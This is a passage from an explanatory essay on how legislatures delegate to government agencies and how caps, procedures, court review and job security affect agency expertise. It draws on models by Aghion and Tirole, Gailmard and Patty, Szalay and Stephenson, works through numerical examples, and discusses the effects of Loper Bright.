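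The form of control differs much more. In American state laws on Medicaid managed care, Huber and Shipan found that 33 percent of the language concerned procedures, such as deadlines, reports and consultation with interest groups. In 30 employment laws from 12 parliamentary systems, the figure was 2.3 percent. The gap seems too large to be explained by the different procedures that health and employment laws may need. Kagan attributes it mainly to politics, because European civil servants and judges are less often political appointees and ministers have firmer control over their departments.

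The Medicaid study's finding about legislators' pay has no close parallel in parliamentary systems, where the government's civil servants draft most bills. Even poorly paid legislators can pass a very detailed law if a ministry has written it.

The EU studies also provide better evidence than research on the American states that expertise affects delegation. The Medicaid study could measure expertise only by the agency head's salary. EU lawmakers can choose between two agents for the same task, so researchers can see which one they prefer as the subject becomes more technical. However, Franchino and Migliorati studied what lawmakers wrote, so their results don't show whether the more expert agent made better decisions.

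Kagan describes a study by Christopher Jewell that examined this more directly in welfare offices in three cities. In Los Angeles, staff worked through detailed federal and state checklists and often failed to meet poor applicants' real needs. German law was also very complex, but staff in Bremen had more training and their superiors trusted them to adapt the rules to individual cases. In Malmö, Swedish staff worked from a two-page national statement of goals and 15 pages of local rules. Their decisions were still consistent, helped by social work degrees, regular discussion of cases and detailed national guidance. A comparison of three offices can't separate the effect of a country's laws from that of staff training, but Bremen suggests that trained staff can work well even under detailed law.

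## Why tight limits can stop an agency from becoming expert

The best cap in the worked example was calculated for an agency that already knew the state of the world. If the agency has to spend resources to find out, the cap also affects whether it does so.

As before, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the agency wants a policy 0.3 above θ. Suppose that nobody knows θ at first, and that the agency can learn it exactly through effort, which it counts as a loss of 0.31 in the same units as its policy loss. If it stays ignorant, it does best to set policy at 0.3, and its expected policy loss is 0.333. If it learns θ, the cap of 0.7 lets it set the policy it wants whenever θ is below 0.4. Above that, policy falls short of what it wants by θ − 0.4, so its expected policy loss is 0.036. Learning θ therefore reduces the agency's expected policy loss by 0.297, which is less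 than the 0.31 it loses through effort, so it doesn't learn θ.

The legislature then gets policy drift but no expertise. The agency sets policy at 0.3 whatever the value of θ, so the legislature loses 0.333 because nobody knows θ and 0.09 because of the agency's bias. The total loss is 0.423, compared with 0.333 if the legislature had decided alone.

A slightly looser cap makes it worthwhile for the agency to become expert. Under a cap of c, an informed agency's expected loss is (1.3 − c)³/6. For knowledge to be worth 0.31, that loss can be at most 0.0233, so c must be at least about 0.78. The legislature's loss is then about 0.073, hardly more than the 0.072 it could achieve with an agency that was expert from the start.

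| Cap | Strictest cut allowed | Value of knowing θ to the agency | Does the agency learn? | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.057 | No | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.167 | No | 0.423 |
| 0.7 | 44% | 0.297 | No | 0.423 |
| About 0.78 | 45.6% | 0.310 | Yes | 0.073 |
| None | No limit | 0.333 | Yes | 0.090 |

In the pollution example, a difference of 1.6 percentage points in the cap determines whether the agency becomes expert or stays ignorant. Legislators are unlikely to know the cost of learning precisely enough to find the lowest cap at which the agency still learns, but setting the cap too low is much worse than setting it too high. Removing it altogether would leave them only another 0.017 worse off, while setting it slightly too low would leave them 0.35 worse off.

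In this example, the cap of 0.7 stops the agency from learning only if the cost of learning is between 0.297 and 0.333. If the cost were lower, the agency would learn anyway, and if it were higher, the agency wouldn't learn even with full discretion. But caps discourage learning much more when the agency is more biased, because the best cap is then tighter. At b = 0.6, the best cap for an expert agency is 0.4, and under that cap knowing θ is worth only 0.085 to the agency.

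*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) studies a more general version in which the agent's effort determines its chance of learning the state. A simple cap is not always the best limit there, and the next section covers other kinds of limit that encourage learning.

Bendor and Meirowitz say that a theory of delegation should account for the resources needed to become a specialist, as well as the principal's ability to make commitments and monitor the agent. They also find that few results depend on risk aversion. In the worked example, discretion encourages learning even without it. If the agency's loss is proportional to the size of the miss, so that it has no particular fear of large errors, knowing θ is worth 0.5 under full discretion and 0.41 under the cap of 0.7.

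### Hold-up

The cap of 0.78 works only if the agency trusts it to last. Once the agency has done its research, the legislature would prefer to go back to 0.7, because the agency would keep its knowledge and the lower cap would reduce the legislature's loss from 0.073 to 0.072. But an agency that expects this won't do the research. If it did, its total loss would be 0.346 (0.31 from learning θ and 0.036 from working under a cap of 0.7), compared with 0.333 if it stayed ignorant.

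Economists call this problem *hold-up*. It can arise when one side must invest in something that is valuable mainly within one relationship, and the other side can change the terms afterwards. For example, a supplier may refuse to build machinery that only one customer can use, because the customer could demand a lower price once it was built. An agency's knowledge of its own program is often a similar investment, since few other employers would pay for it.

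The legislature would gain less than 0.001 by going back to the lower cap. But if the agency expects the legislature to go back, the legislature loses the benefit of expertise, which is worth about 0.26 compared with deciding alone. Legislators might well forgo so small a gain, if only because amending a law takes time and votes.

Legislators would be more tempted to break their promise if the agency were more biased. At b = 0.6, they would need a cap of about 1.08 to make learning worth 0.31 to the agency. In the pollution example, that cap would allow a cut of 51.6 percent, which is stricter than safety could ever require. The legislators' loss would be 0.302, only slightly less than if they decided alone. Once the agency had learned, they could reduce that loss to 0.216 by returning to the cap of 0.4. They would gain nearly a hundred times as much from breaking their promise as they would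 at b = 0.3, so an agency whose aims are far from the legislature's has good reason to doubt that its discretion will last.

Ball and Gao assume that the principal can commit to the limits it announces, so their model doesn't include hold-up. Their results describe what a legislature could achieve if agencies believed its promises.

### Formal and real authority

Legislators can also discourage an agency from learning, without changing the law, if it expects them to overrule its decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But if she knows nothing about the options and her aims are reasonably close to his, she does better to approve his proposal than to choose for herself,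 so he has real authority.

In their model, both people can investigate a set of possible projects, some of which would be so harmful that neither wants to choose blindly. The subordinate learns about the projects with probability e and the superior with probability E, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the superior learns about the projects, she chooses the one she likes best. If only the subordinate does, his favorite goes ahead. His work therefore affects the result only when she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, so he gains less from investigating when she investigates more.

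For example, suppose the superior's favorite project is worth 1 to her and the subordinate's favorite is worth 0.8 to her. He values his own favorite at 1. Let E be her chance of learning about the projects and e be his. His effort costs him e²/2, so he does best to choose e = 1 − E. If she never investigates, he always learns, and she gets 0.8. If she investigates enough to have a 25 percent chance of learning, he reduces his own chance to 75 percent. She then gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.70, which is less than 0.8 even before counting the cost of her effort.

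She would like to promise not to investigate, but he wouldn't believe her, because she can always hope to find something better than his proposal. If investigating reduces her payoff by 0.8E², she will choose a 25 percent chance of learning and end up with 0.65. Now suppose she becomes so busy that investigating reduces her payoff by three times as much. She reduces her chance of learning to 5 percent, and he raises his to 95 percent. She ends up with about 0.77, which is more than before because it has become harder for her to interfere.

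Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should have more subordinates than she can properly supervise. In their model, the best-run organization keeps hiring past the point where another subordinate would pay for himself if nobody's effort changed. The extra work makes it believable that she won't interfere. They point out that promising to play golf wouldn't have the same effect, because she could always come back to the office. A patient superior who deals with many subordinates over time can also build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters.

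These benefits depend on how similar the two people's aims are. If the subordinate's favorite project were worth only 0.3 to the superior, she would get 0.3 if she never investigated and 0.42, before costs, if she investigated with a 25 percent chance of learning. The argument also applies to initiative, not misconduct. Closer checking improves behavior when both sides know in advance what would be wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion.

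When their aims differ widely, a subordinate may also hide what he already knows from his superior, because the information would help her investigate and overrule him. In this model, someone with formal authority has no such reason to hide information, since nobody can overrule him. This suggests that the secrecy Weber saw in officials may be partly a response to their masters' power over them.

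Legislatures usually keep formal authority over agencies after delegating, because they can repeal or amend the laws they pass. An agency's real authority then depends on how likely legislators are to intervene. Earlier sections treated part-time legislators with few staff as badly placed to control agencies. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the same weakness could make an agency more willing to become expert, as long as its aims are fairly close to the legislature's. The Medicaid study can't show whether this happens, because it measured how much legislatures wrote and didn't measure how much agencies learned.

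### Slackers and zealots

So far the agency has been a single decision-maker that always cares about policy. Gailmard and Patty, in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), ask which people would choose to become experts and stay in government. They divide officials into *zealots*, who care about policy and disagree somewhat with the legislature about it, and *slackers*, who care only about pay and the effort of learning. The terms describe only motives, so a zealot may hold quite moderate views.

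The model covers two periods, with the following sequence of moves.

1. The legislature sets a range of policies from which the official may choose.
2. The official discovers whether he or she is a zealot or a slacker. The legislature knows only how common each type is.
3. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert.
4. An expert learns the state of the world. An official who didn't pay knows no more than the legislature. The official then chooses a policy within the permitted range.
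5. The official decides whether to stay in government or take a better-paid job elsewhere.
6. An official who wants to stay can do so with probability p, which measures how secure the job is. The legislature then sets a new range of policies, taking into account whether the official is an expert. If the official leaves or loses the job, a new official takes over and faces the same choices about learning and policy.

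An expert who stays also learns the state of the world in the second period without investing in expertise again. Zealots still care about policy after they leave, so the next official's decisions affect a zealot who resigns.

The legislature can't commit to future grants of discretion. In each period it sets the range that suits it best at the time, so an official can't count on more discretion than the legislature will later want to give. The legislature's own interest partly solves the hold-up problem, because it benefits from letting an expert in office decide. Officials who stay without learning get no discretion, since they know no more than the legislature does.

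### When a zealot will invest

A zealot compares learning and trying to stay with remaining ignorant and leaving. Let k be the cost of learning and G the benefit of making an informed decision in the first period. Let V be the zealot's policy payoff in the second period from staying as an expert, R the expected policy payoff if somebody else has the job, and S the pay given up by staying. Gailmard and Patty's condition for investing can then be written as

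G + p × (V − R − S) ≥ k.

The zealot gets G whether or not they can stay, but gets the rest only if they can, so the rest is multiplied by p. Gailmard and Patty assume that the cost of becoming expert is too high for one period to justify, even with full discretion, but low enough that two periods could.

Gailmard and Patty assume that losses are proportional to the size of the miss. In the worked example, knowing the state is therefore worth 0.41 to a zealot with a bias of 0.3 who can choose any policy from −0.7 to 0.7. If half of all officials are zealots, learning costs 0.55, and staying in government means giving up pay worth 0.03, the legislature does best to offer this range to both new officials and experts who stay.

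A replacement has a 50 percent chance of being a zealot who will also learn, in which case the first zealot loses nothing by leaving. Otherwise the replacement will be ignorant, and the first zealot loses 0.41. The difference between V and R is therefore half of 0.41, or 0.205, and the condition becomes 0.41 + p × (0.205 − 0.03) ≥ 0.55. This holds only if p is at least 0.8, so zealots with less than an 80 percent chance of keeping their jobs won't become experts.

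Job security gives officials a reason to learn because they have more time to benefit from what they learn. Patronage systems, in which new governments hand out jobs to their supporters, remove this incentive even if they hire the same people. Gailmard and Patty therefore defend civil service tenure against the common complaint that it makes government inefficient, though they don't claim that reformers introduced it to encourage expertise. In the United States, tenure came mainly from a series of executive orders in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, after the Pendleton Act of 1883 created the framework for a professional civil service.

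Tenure encourages zealots to become experts only if they also have discretion over policy. Without that discretion, they would gain nothing from learning, even in a secure job. If they might lose it next year, they would gain too little.

Having more zealots can also reduce expertise. If 60 percent of officials in the example were zealots, even complete job security would give each of them a benefit of only 0.544, less than the 0.55 needed to justify the effort of becoming an expert. Zealots benefit from one another's work, so when there are many, each has a better chance of leaving that effort to someone else.

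### No expertise, or expertise with an agenda

Slackers never become experts in this model. They don't care about policy, and their knowledge won't raise their pay inside or outside government, so they gain nothing from the effort of learning. They leave after the first period because other jobs pay more. Zealots stay only if they have become experts, so there are two possible outcomes.

Under a "regime of clerkship", a phrase Gailmard and Patty borrow from the historian and political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the legislature gives no discretion, nobody learns, and everyone leaves after one period. Under what Gailmard and Patty call *politicized competence*, zealots learn and stay, and the legislature lets them decide. In the example with p = 0.8, the legislature's expected loss over both periods is 1.00 under clerkship and 0.74 under politicized competence, so it prefers experts with an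 agenda to no experts.

Many reformers hoped for a third outcome, *neutral competence*, in which experts carry out whatever policy their political masters choose. In the model, a slacker with expertise would do this because he has no reason to do anything else. But the legislature can't make a slacker learn, because the only incentive to learn it can offer is discretion, which is worthless to someone who doesn't care what the policy is. Higher pay for everyone would persuade slackers to stay, but they could collect it without learning anything.

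This result depends on zealots and the legislature disagreeing. Gailmard and Patty note that if there were no policy conflict, people who cared about policy would learn and would use their knowledge as the legislature wanted. A scientist who wants the pollution limit to be exactly right, with no extra margin of safety, would be an expert of this kind. The model therefore allows for loyal experts, but not for experts who are loyal because they are indifferent to policy. Gailmard and Patty think complete agreement between legislators and officials is rare.

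Clerkship is more likely when jobs are insecure, government pay is much lower than pay elsewhere, or learning takes a lot of time, effort or money. The legislature may also prefer clerkship when a subject involves little uncertainty. Greater disagreement between zealots and the legislature makes zealots keener to learn and stay, because they would dislike what a replacement without discretion would do. But it also makes their decisions worse for the legislature, which prefers to give no discretion at all when the disagreement is large enough.

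Clark and Patty (2020), in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, apply similar reasoning to governments that already have experts. In their model, a policymaker chooses a policy, and an expert resigns if the policy is too far from what they want. An expert who stays reduces the damage if a disaster happens. Policymakers with extreme views have to compromise more to keep a given expert, so they are more willing to let the expert go and are less prepared for a disaster. As an illustration rather than a test of the model, they suggest that this happened at the Environmental Protection Agency, where many career staff left in 2017 after its policies shifted to the right.

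### Changing the assumptions

Several of Gailmard and Patty's assumptions do not fit every agency. One is that an official's expertise is of little use elsewhere. Their results still hold if other employers value some of it, as long as the outside reward is too small to make slackers learn. But the reward is clearly large enough in some jobs, such as federal bank examiner, where officials learn to assess risk in ways that banks will pay for.

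Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, modeled both kinds of agency. When private employers value the expertise, slackers and zealots both learn and get promoted. The slackers then leave for better pay, while zealots may stay for less because they enjoy responsibility for policy. An agency can therefore create expertise without offering discretion, but it can keep some of that expertise only if the work still appeals to zealots.

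Cameron and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the government can't pay people to learn. Their model lets an agency set an examination and give a higher salary to those who pass. In one of their examples, where the expertise has no value elsewhere, preparing for promotion costs an official 0.20 and raises pay by only 0.07. Slackers don't apply, but zealots do because they also value the policy work itself at 0.13. The agency could offer a raise large enough to attract slackers, but it wouldn't want to, because the examination can't make people use what they have learned and slackers in this model do no policy work once promoted.

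This is a more demanding view of expertise than Gailmard and Patty's, in which a slacker who had learned the state of the world would choose the right policy. A government that could observe learning and pay for it could obtain neutral expertise if using knowledge took no further effort, but paying for qualifications isn't enough if using it takes effort that nobody can measure. Gailmard and Patty add that if the legislature couldn't tell who had learned, bonuses for learning wouldn't work, but discretion still would, because only experts who cared about policy would choose to stay.

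In Cameron and colleagues' model, pay and promotion reduce the conflict between control and competence but don't remove it. As the aims of an agency's political head and its managers move apart, the head reviews more of the managers' proposals and sets a lower standard for promotion, because the managers' work is worth less to the head. The effect of review on managers' effort depends on what the head does when a review reveals nothing. If the head then approves the proposal, more review discourages effort, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the head then rejects it, more review encourages effort, because good proposals have a better chance of approval.

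The assumption that the legislature can't commit to future discretion also matters. Gailmard and Patty argue that a binding promise wouldn't improve on politicized competence, but it could help when the condition for investing narrowly fails. Suppose the cost of learning in the example rises to 0.60 and jobs are completely secure. A zealot's benefit is then 0.585, so nobody learns and the legislature's total loss is 1.00. A binding promise of unlimited discretion in the second period would raise the benefit to 0.675, so zealots would learn and the legislature's loss would fall to 0.75.

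Gailmard and Patty also assume that the legislature can't punish officials for their past policies, and they leave the effects of such punishment to later work. In the worked example, the effects would depend on what the legislature punished. If it dismissed anyone whose policy departed from its own ideal, a zealot could keep the job only by setting policy at that ideal. Knowing the state would then be worth 0.20 to the zealot in each period instead of 0.41, and even two periods in office wouldn't justify a cost of 0.55. But if the legislature dismissed officials only for decisions that showed they hadn't done the research, it would add a penalty for ignorance without reducing the reward for expertise.

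## Procedures, reviews and limits that keep experts working

A cap discourages research because it rules out policies that an agency would choose only if it were informed. In the worked example, an agency that knows nothing about θ orders a cut of 36 percent, so a cap of 44 percent doesn't affect it. If legislators instead forbid the policy an uninformed agency would choose, staying uninformed becomes worse for the agency and it has more reason to learn. Whether control reduces expertise depends on the kind of control as well as how tight it is.

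### Forbidding the safe middle

Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studied an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants but has to pay for the research. His numerical example fits the pollution rule. Suppose the necessary cut is 10 percent with probability 3/8, 30 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/8. If the rule misses the necessary cut by 20 percentage points, the legislature and the agency each suffer a loss of 4. If it misses by 40 points, they each suffer a loss of 16.

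| | Law permits 10, 30 or 50 percent | Law permits only 10 or 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the agency stays ignorant | 3 | 7 |
| Expected loss if it learns the right figure | 0 | 1 |
| Value of learning to the agency | 3 | 6 |

An uninformed agency plays it safe by choosing 30. If the law forbids 30, the agency has to gamble on 10 or 50 and may miss by 40 points. The ban does much less harm to an informed agency, which wants 30 only a quarter of the time.

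If learning costs 3.5, the agency will do the research only under the ban, which cuts the legislature's expected loss from 3 to 1 but raises the agency's total loss from 3 to 4.5. Szalay assumes that the principal has to compensate the agent for this increase, in which case the ban is worthwhile only if learning costs between 3 and 4. A legislature that can give an existing agency the task without paying it more would gain at any cost between 3 and 6.

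Szalay suggests this explains why a judge has to acquit or convict, even when the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. The judge can't choose a compromise verdict to avoid studying a difficult case. Similarly, a competition authority sometimes has to decide whether a merger would harm consumers, and can't just list the arguments on each side.

The same approach works for the biased agency in the earlier example, which would spend 0.31 on learning θ only if the cap was at least 0.78. Suppose legislators keep the tighter cap of 0.7 but also forbid cuts between 33.7 and 38.3 percent, a narrow band around the 36 percent cut the agency would order without knowing θ. This is just enough to make the agency learn θ, and the legislature's loss is 0.0725, about the same as under the looser cap. If they widen the band to 32 to 40 percent, knowing θ is worth 0.335 to the agency, slightly more than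 under full discretion, and the legislature's loss rises only to 0.075.

To use such a ban, legislators need to know what an uninformed agency would choose, and they need to keep the ban even when the agency reports that the forbidden policy is right. If the agency expected them to give way, it could make that report without doing any research. Szalay therefore limits his argument to cases in which the principal can't reconsider, such as trials, because legislators don't rewrite the criminal law for each defendant.

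### Control through procedure

Legislators can also control how an agency makes decisions without limiting what it may decide. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast begin *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* with the Clean Air Act. In 1970, Congress made the new Environmental Protection Agency responsible for air pollution and placed few requirements on how it wrote rules. In 1977, Congress replaced these arrangements with much more intricate ones.

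Most federal agencies follow a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and explains its final decision. An agency that finds a 50 percent cut necessary can still order one, but it has to announce its plan and reasons first. Factory owners and environmental groups then have time to complain to legislators, who can learn about drift without monitoring the agency themselves. The comments may also contain facts the agency lacks, such as what new filters would cost.

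McCubbins and his colleagues also argued that legislators can use procedures to favor particular groups, for example by requiring an agency to consult them. Political scientists call this deck-stacking. The evidence for it is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tests the idea on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, pays to doctors. During notice and comment, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. Spence's 1999 study of hydroelectric licensing found that procedures did influence decisions, but mainly when legislators had designed them to make a particular decision harder.

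Procedures also have little effect if an agency can avoid them. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, report that over the previous year the administration had cut back public participation in rulemaking. It used exceptions in the law, asked courts to intervene and worked with Congress to deregulate quickly with little expertise, data or outside comment.

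Bawn (1995) argued in *Political Control Versus Expertise* that procedures designed to promote technical competence often let an agency drift from what legislators want, while those designed to promote political control bring in little new technical information. Legislators then have to choose how independent to make the agency.

In a simple model of this choice, the agency has independence *a*, from 0 to 1. Its drift is *a* times its bias *b*, and it removes a share *a* of the legislature's uncertainty about the right policy. On the scale used earlier, the legislature's loss is a²b² + (1 − a)/3. This loss is smallest at an independence of 0.46 if the bias is 0.6, and at full independence if the bias is 0.3. If the subject is twice as uncertain, the second term doubles, and the best independence for an agency with a bias of 0.6 rises to 0.93.

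This calculation produces a trade-off because it assumes that an agency learns more when it has more independence. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, points out that Bawn made the same kind of assumption without deriving it. In his own model, making an agency's work harder can lead it to do either more or less research.

### When red tape leads to more research

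Stephenson studied requirements that make it harder for an agency to adopt a rule. For example, an American court can reject a rule if the agency hasn't examined the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation, which lawyers call "hard look" review. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews major rules and can delay them by asking for more analysis.

Suppose an agency thinks the net benefit of a rule is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 6. The average is 1, so the agency would adopt the rule without more information. Learning the true figure is worth 0.8 because it would let the agency avoid adopting a harmful rule. Now suppose that having to satisfy a court reduces the agency's gain from adopting the rule by 1. The expected gain from adopting it without research falls to zero, and the value of learning the true figure rises to 1.25. A second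 agency thinks the net benefit is between −6 and 4, so it wouldn't adopt the rule without more information. For this agency, the same requirement makes research less attractive.

| Cost of getting the rule adopted | Value of research to an agency inclined to regulate | Value of research to an agency inclined not to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

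Research is most useful to an agency that can't decide without it. If an agency leans toward regulating, a moderate burden on issuing a rule makes it less sure that it should, which gives it more reason to do research. A heavy burden makes it almost sure that it shouldn't, so it has little reason to do research. If an agency already leans against the rule, any added burden gives it less reason to find out whether it is wrong. Legislators could encourage that agency to do research by making inaction more burdensome, for instance by requiring it to justify leaving the old rules in place.

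Stephenson extends this to a choice among many policies. An agency learns more if an overseer makes it harder to adopt the policy the agency would choose when uninformed, and less if the overseer makes it harder to adopt any other policy. This explains why Szalay's ban and a cap have opposite effects.

An overseer may want to impose burdens even on an agency it completely agrees with. The effort of research falls mostly on the agency, so it does less than the overseer would like. If the agency is already inclined to regulate, a demanding review can bring its research closer to the right amount.

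Supporters of strict court review usually argue that an agency has to know its subject to win in court. Critics reply that agencies move money from scientists to lawyers to build a defensible record. In Stephenson's model, review affects research even if both sides are wrong and judges can't tell an informed agency from an ignorant one. But strict review also prevents some useful rules. If review imposes a cost of 3 on adopting a rule, an agency that learns the rule's benefit is 2 won't adopt it.

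### Work that overseers can see

A court can more easily check whether an agency held hearings and answered objections than judge its science. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) modeled an overseer who sees only some of an agency's work and can only accept or reject its rule.

For example, suppose the quality of a rule is the square root of the visible work plus the square root of the hidden work, and each unit of work lowers the agency's payoff by 1. Without oversight, the agency does 0.25 units of each and produces a quality of 1. Now suppose a court will accept only a quality of at least 1.5. The court knows that the agency will still do only 0.25 units of hidden work, since doing more would not affect the court's decision. It therefore insists on 1 unit of visible work, and the agency does 1.25 units in total. If the court could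 see both kinds of work, the agency could reach the same quality with 0.5625 units of each, or 1.125 in total.

The court gets a better rule, but the agency does too much visible work and too little hidden work. It may even abandon a rule worth having. With efficient work, the agency would get 0.375 (1.5 − 1.125) from the rule, but under the court's review it gets only 0.25. If the existing policy is worth 0.3 to the agency, it will keep that policy instead.

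The agency would therefore like the court to see more of its work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that forcing agencies to disclose information wouldn't help, because agencies have no reason to hide it. Making disclosure easier or giving the overseer more expertise would be more useful. They also find that the value of oversight depends on what is wrong with the agency. If it is lazy, society can benefit from an overseer who is more hostile to regulation than the public is, as long as the agency doesn't stop regulating. If drift is the only serious problem, society does at least as well by removing the oversight or banning the regulation.

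Federal agencies' explanations of their rules may be work done for show. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. According to *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026), these statements have grown much longer as agencies try to protect themselves from critical courts. Length alone doesn't show that the extra work is wasted, because a longer explanation may also contain better analysis.

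### The end of Chevron deference

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to decide for themselves which interpretation is best. If judges choose without considering what an agency knows, its staff have less reason to study how each interpretation would work in practice.

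But the best interpretation of a statute may be that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Phrases such as "appropriate and necessary" can give the agency that discretion, and a court then checks only that the agency has stayed within its authority and acted reasonably. *Loper Bright* therefore threatens an agency's discretion most when Congress didn't clearly grant it.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, examined 91 cases from the first fourteen months after the decision.

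| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The court found the law unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The law gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best interpretation itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Judges may still give weight to an agency's experience and reasoning, but they did so in only 15 of the 49 cases in which they chose the interpretation themselves. Agencies won 8 of those 15, about the same share as in the other 34. A clear grant of discretion seems to protect an agency much better than an appeal to its expertise. However, the groups of cases differ in other ways, and a judge who supports a rule may be more willing to find that Congress granted discretion.

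Agencies had won more often under *Chevron*. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that federal appeals courts upheld 71 percent of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013. The two sides disagree about what the fall in agency wins means. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that welcomed *Loper Bright*, responded to Goodwin and Holm with *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), which treats the fall as a sign that judges are doing what the Court intended.

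Agencies' win rates in court are a poor guide to the effect of judicial deference, because agencies may respond to deference by making bolder claims. They could then lose as often as before while exercising more power. Stiglitz (2026) makes this point in *Deference Realities* and tries to allow for it in a study of about 500,000 published federal cases since 1875. He found no consistent link between the official doctrine and how often agencies won, including when the Supreme Court introduced *Chevron*. He suggests that judges lack the time to examine most agency decisions from scratch, and that when they care about a case, they can usually reach the result they want under any doctrine.

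Interviews give a better idea of what has changed inside agencies. Law professor Daniel Deacon interviewed nineteen current and former career officials who had drafted explanations of rules, and described their answers in *Loper Bright's Impact*, a post on the Notice & Comment blog. Most said their agencies had stopped relying on *Chevron* years earlier. Some lawyers were now less likely to offer policy staff several possible interpretations, and more likely to tell them the law wouldn't support a particular result. This could leave expertise unused if lawyers rule out an option before the experts have compared it with the others. But few interviewees saw a dramatic change, and some weren't worried because they thought Congress had clearly given their agency discretion.

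The rule that led to the case shows how much discretion an agency can keep. It required herring boats to pay for the monitors they carried, and the fishermen who challenged it won at the Supreme Court. But in July 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island upheld the rule in a companion case. Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* (2025) reports that the judge decided Congress had explicitly given the fisheries agency discretion. The fishermen's appeal was still pending in 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026). Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* describes how the government has also moved to drop the monitoring requirement.

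Other agencies have had less success. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation also reports that an appeals court refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and struck down its 21-cent cap on card swipe fees. But an attorney quoted in Lucero (2026), *Treasury's Rule Pace Unchanged After Loper Bright, Atty Says*, thought Loper Bright had not significantly changed how fast the Treasury was making rules. This is only weak evidence that the Treasury's incentives to learn have survived, because an agency could keep up its pace while doing less research for each rule.

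### When an agency can't comply

The controls described so far work only if an agency can do what its overseers ask. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, argue that a less capable agency also has less incentive to obey the law, because it can't be sure that its efforts to comply will succeed.

For example, suppose an agency wants factories to cut emissions by 43 percent, but the law caps the cut at 40. The agency's loss is the square of how far it aims below 43, plus a penalty if the actual cut exceeds the cap. A competent agency always gets within one point of what it aims for, so it can comply by aiming for 39, at a loss of 16. A weak agency may miss by up to ten points in either direction, with every error equally likely. To be certain of complying, it would have to aim for 30, at a loss of 169.

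With a penalty of 60, the competent agency always complies. The weak agency does best by aiming for 41.5 percent, and it breaks the law 57.5 percent of the time. The legislature would have to raise the penalty to 520 to make the weak agency always comply, but any penalty above 16 is enough for the competent agency. Training the weak agency's staff would therefore improve both its competence and the legislature's control over it.

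Politicians may still not pay for the training. Huber and McCarty conclude that when agencies have little capacity, politicians have little incentive to reform them or the other institutions that good policymaking requires, such as courts. Politicians can then remain stuck with officials who lack expertise and do not obey them.

### The legislature's own experts

Legislators can also hire their own experts. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on scientific questions until 1995. *Loper Bright* has renewed interest in how Congress writes laws. In July 2025, former representative Allyson Schwartz presented the report "Legislating After Loper" to a Senate subcommittee. She said it offers practical ways to meet the Court's expectations for legislative process and language (Schwartz, 2025,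 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*).

The legislature's staff are likely to share its aims more closely than an agency does, but they cover many subjects and usually know less about each. They may also discourage the agency from learning, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior who investigates for herself. The agency in the earlier example was just willing to spend 0.31 on learning θ under a cap of 0.78. If legislative staff have a 10 percent chance of finding the right figure, which legislators would then impose, the agency's knowledge matters only 90 percent of the time. That knowledge is then worth about 0.28 to the agency, and even full discretion would raise its value only to 0.30. Both values are below 0.31, so the agency stops doing research, and the legislature's loss rises from 0.073 to 0.38.

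Legislators could avoid that loss by relying on their staff instead of the agency, but the staff would have to find the right figure about 78 percent of the time to do as well as the agency did. A smaller staff may be more useful for checking whether the agency has done its research than for repeating it. If the staff can recognize good work that a court or committee would miss, the agency has less reason to do work just for appearances. But the legislature still has to trust its own experts. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson warn that an overseer who hires experts may create a new delegation problem within its own organization.

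Agencies give up less control when they rely on outside advisory committees, because the members have usually learned the subject in other jobs. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside doctors and statisticians for advice on some new drugs. The agency doesn't need to offer them discretion to motivate them to gain expertise, and it can ignore their advice.

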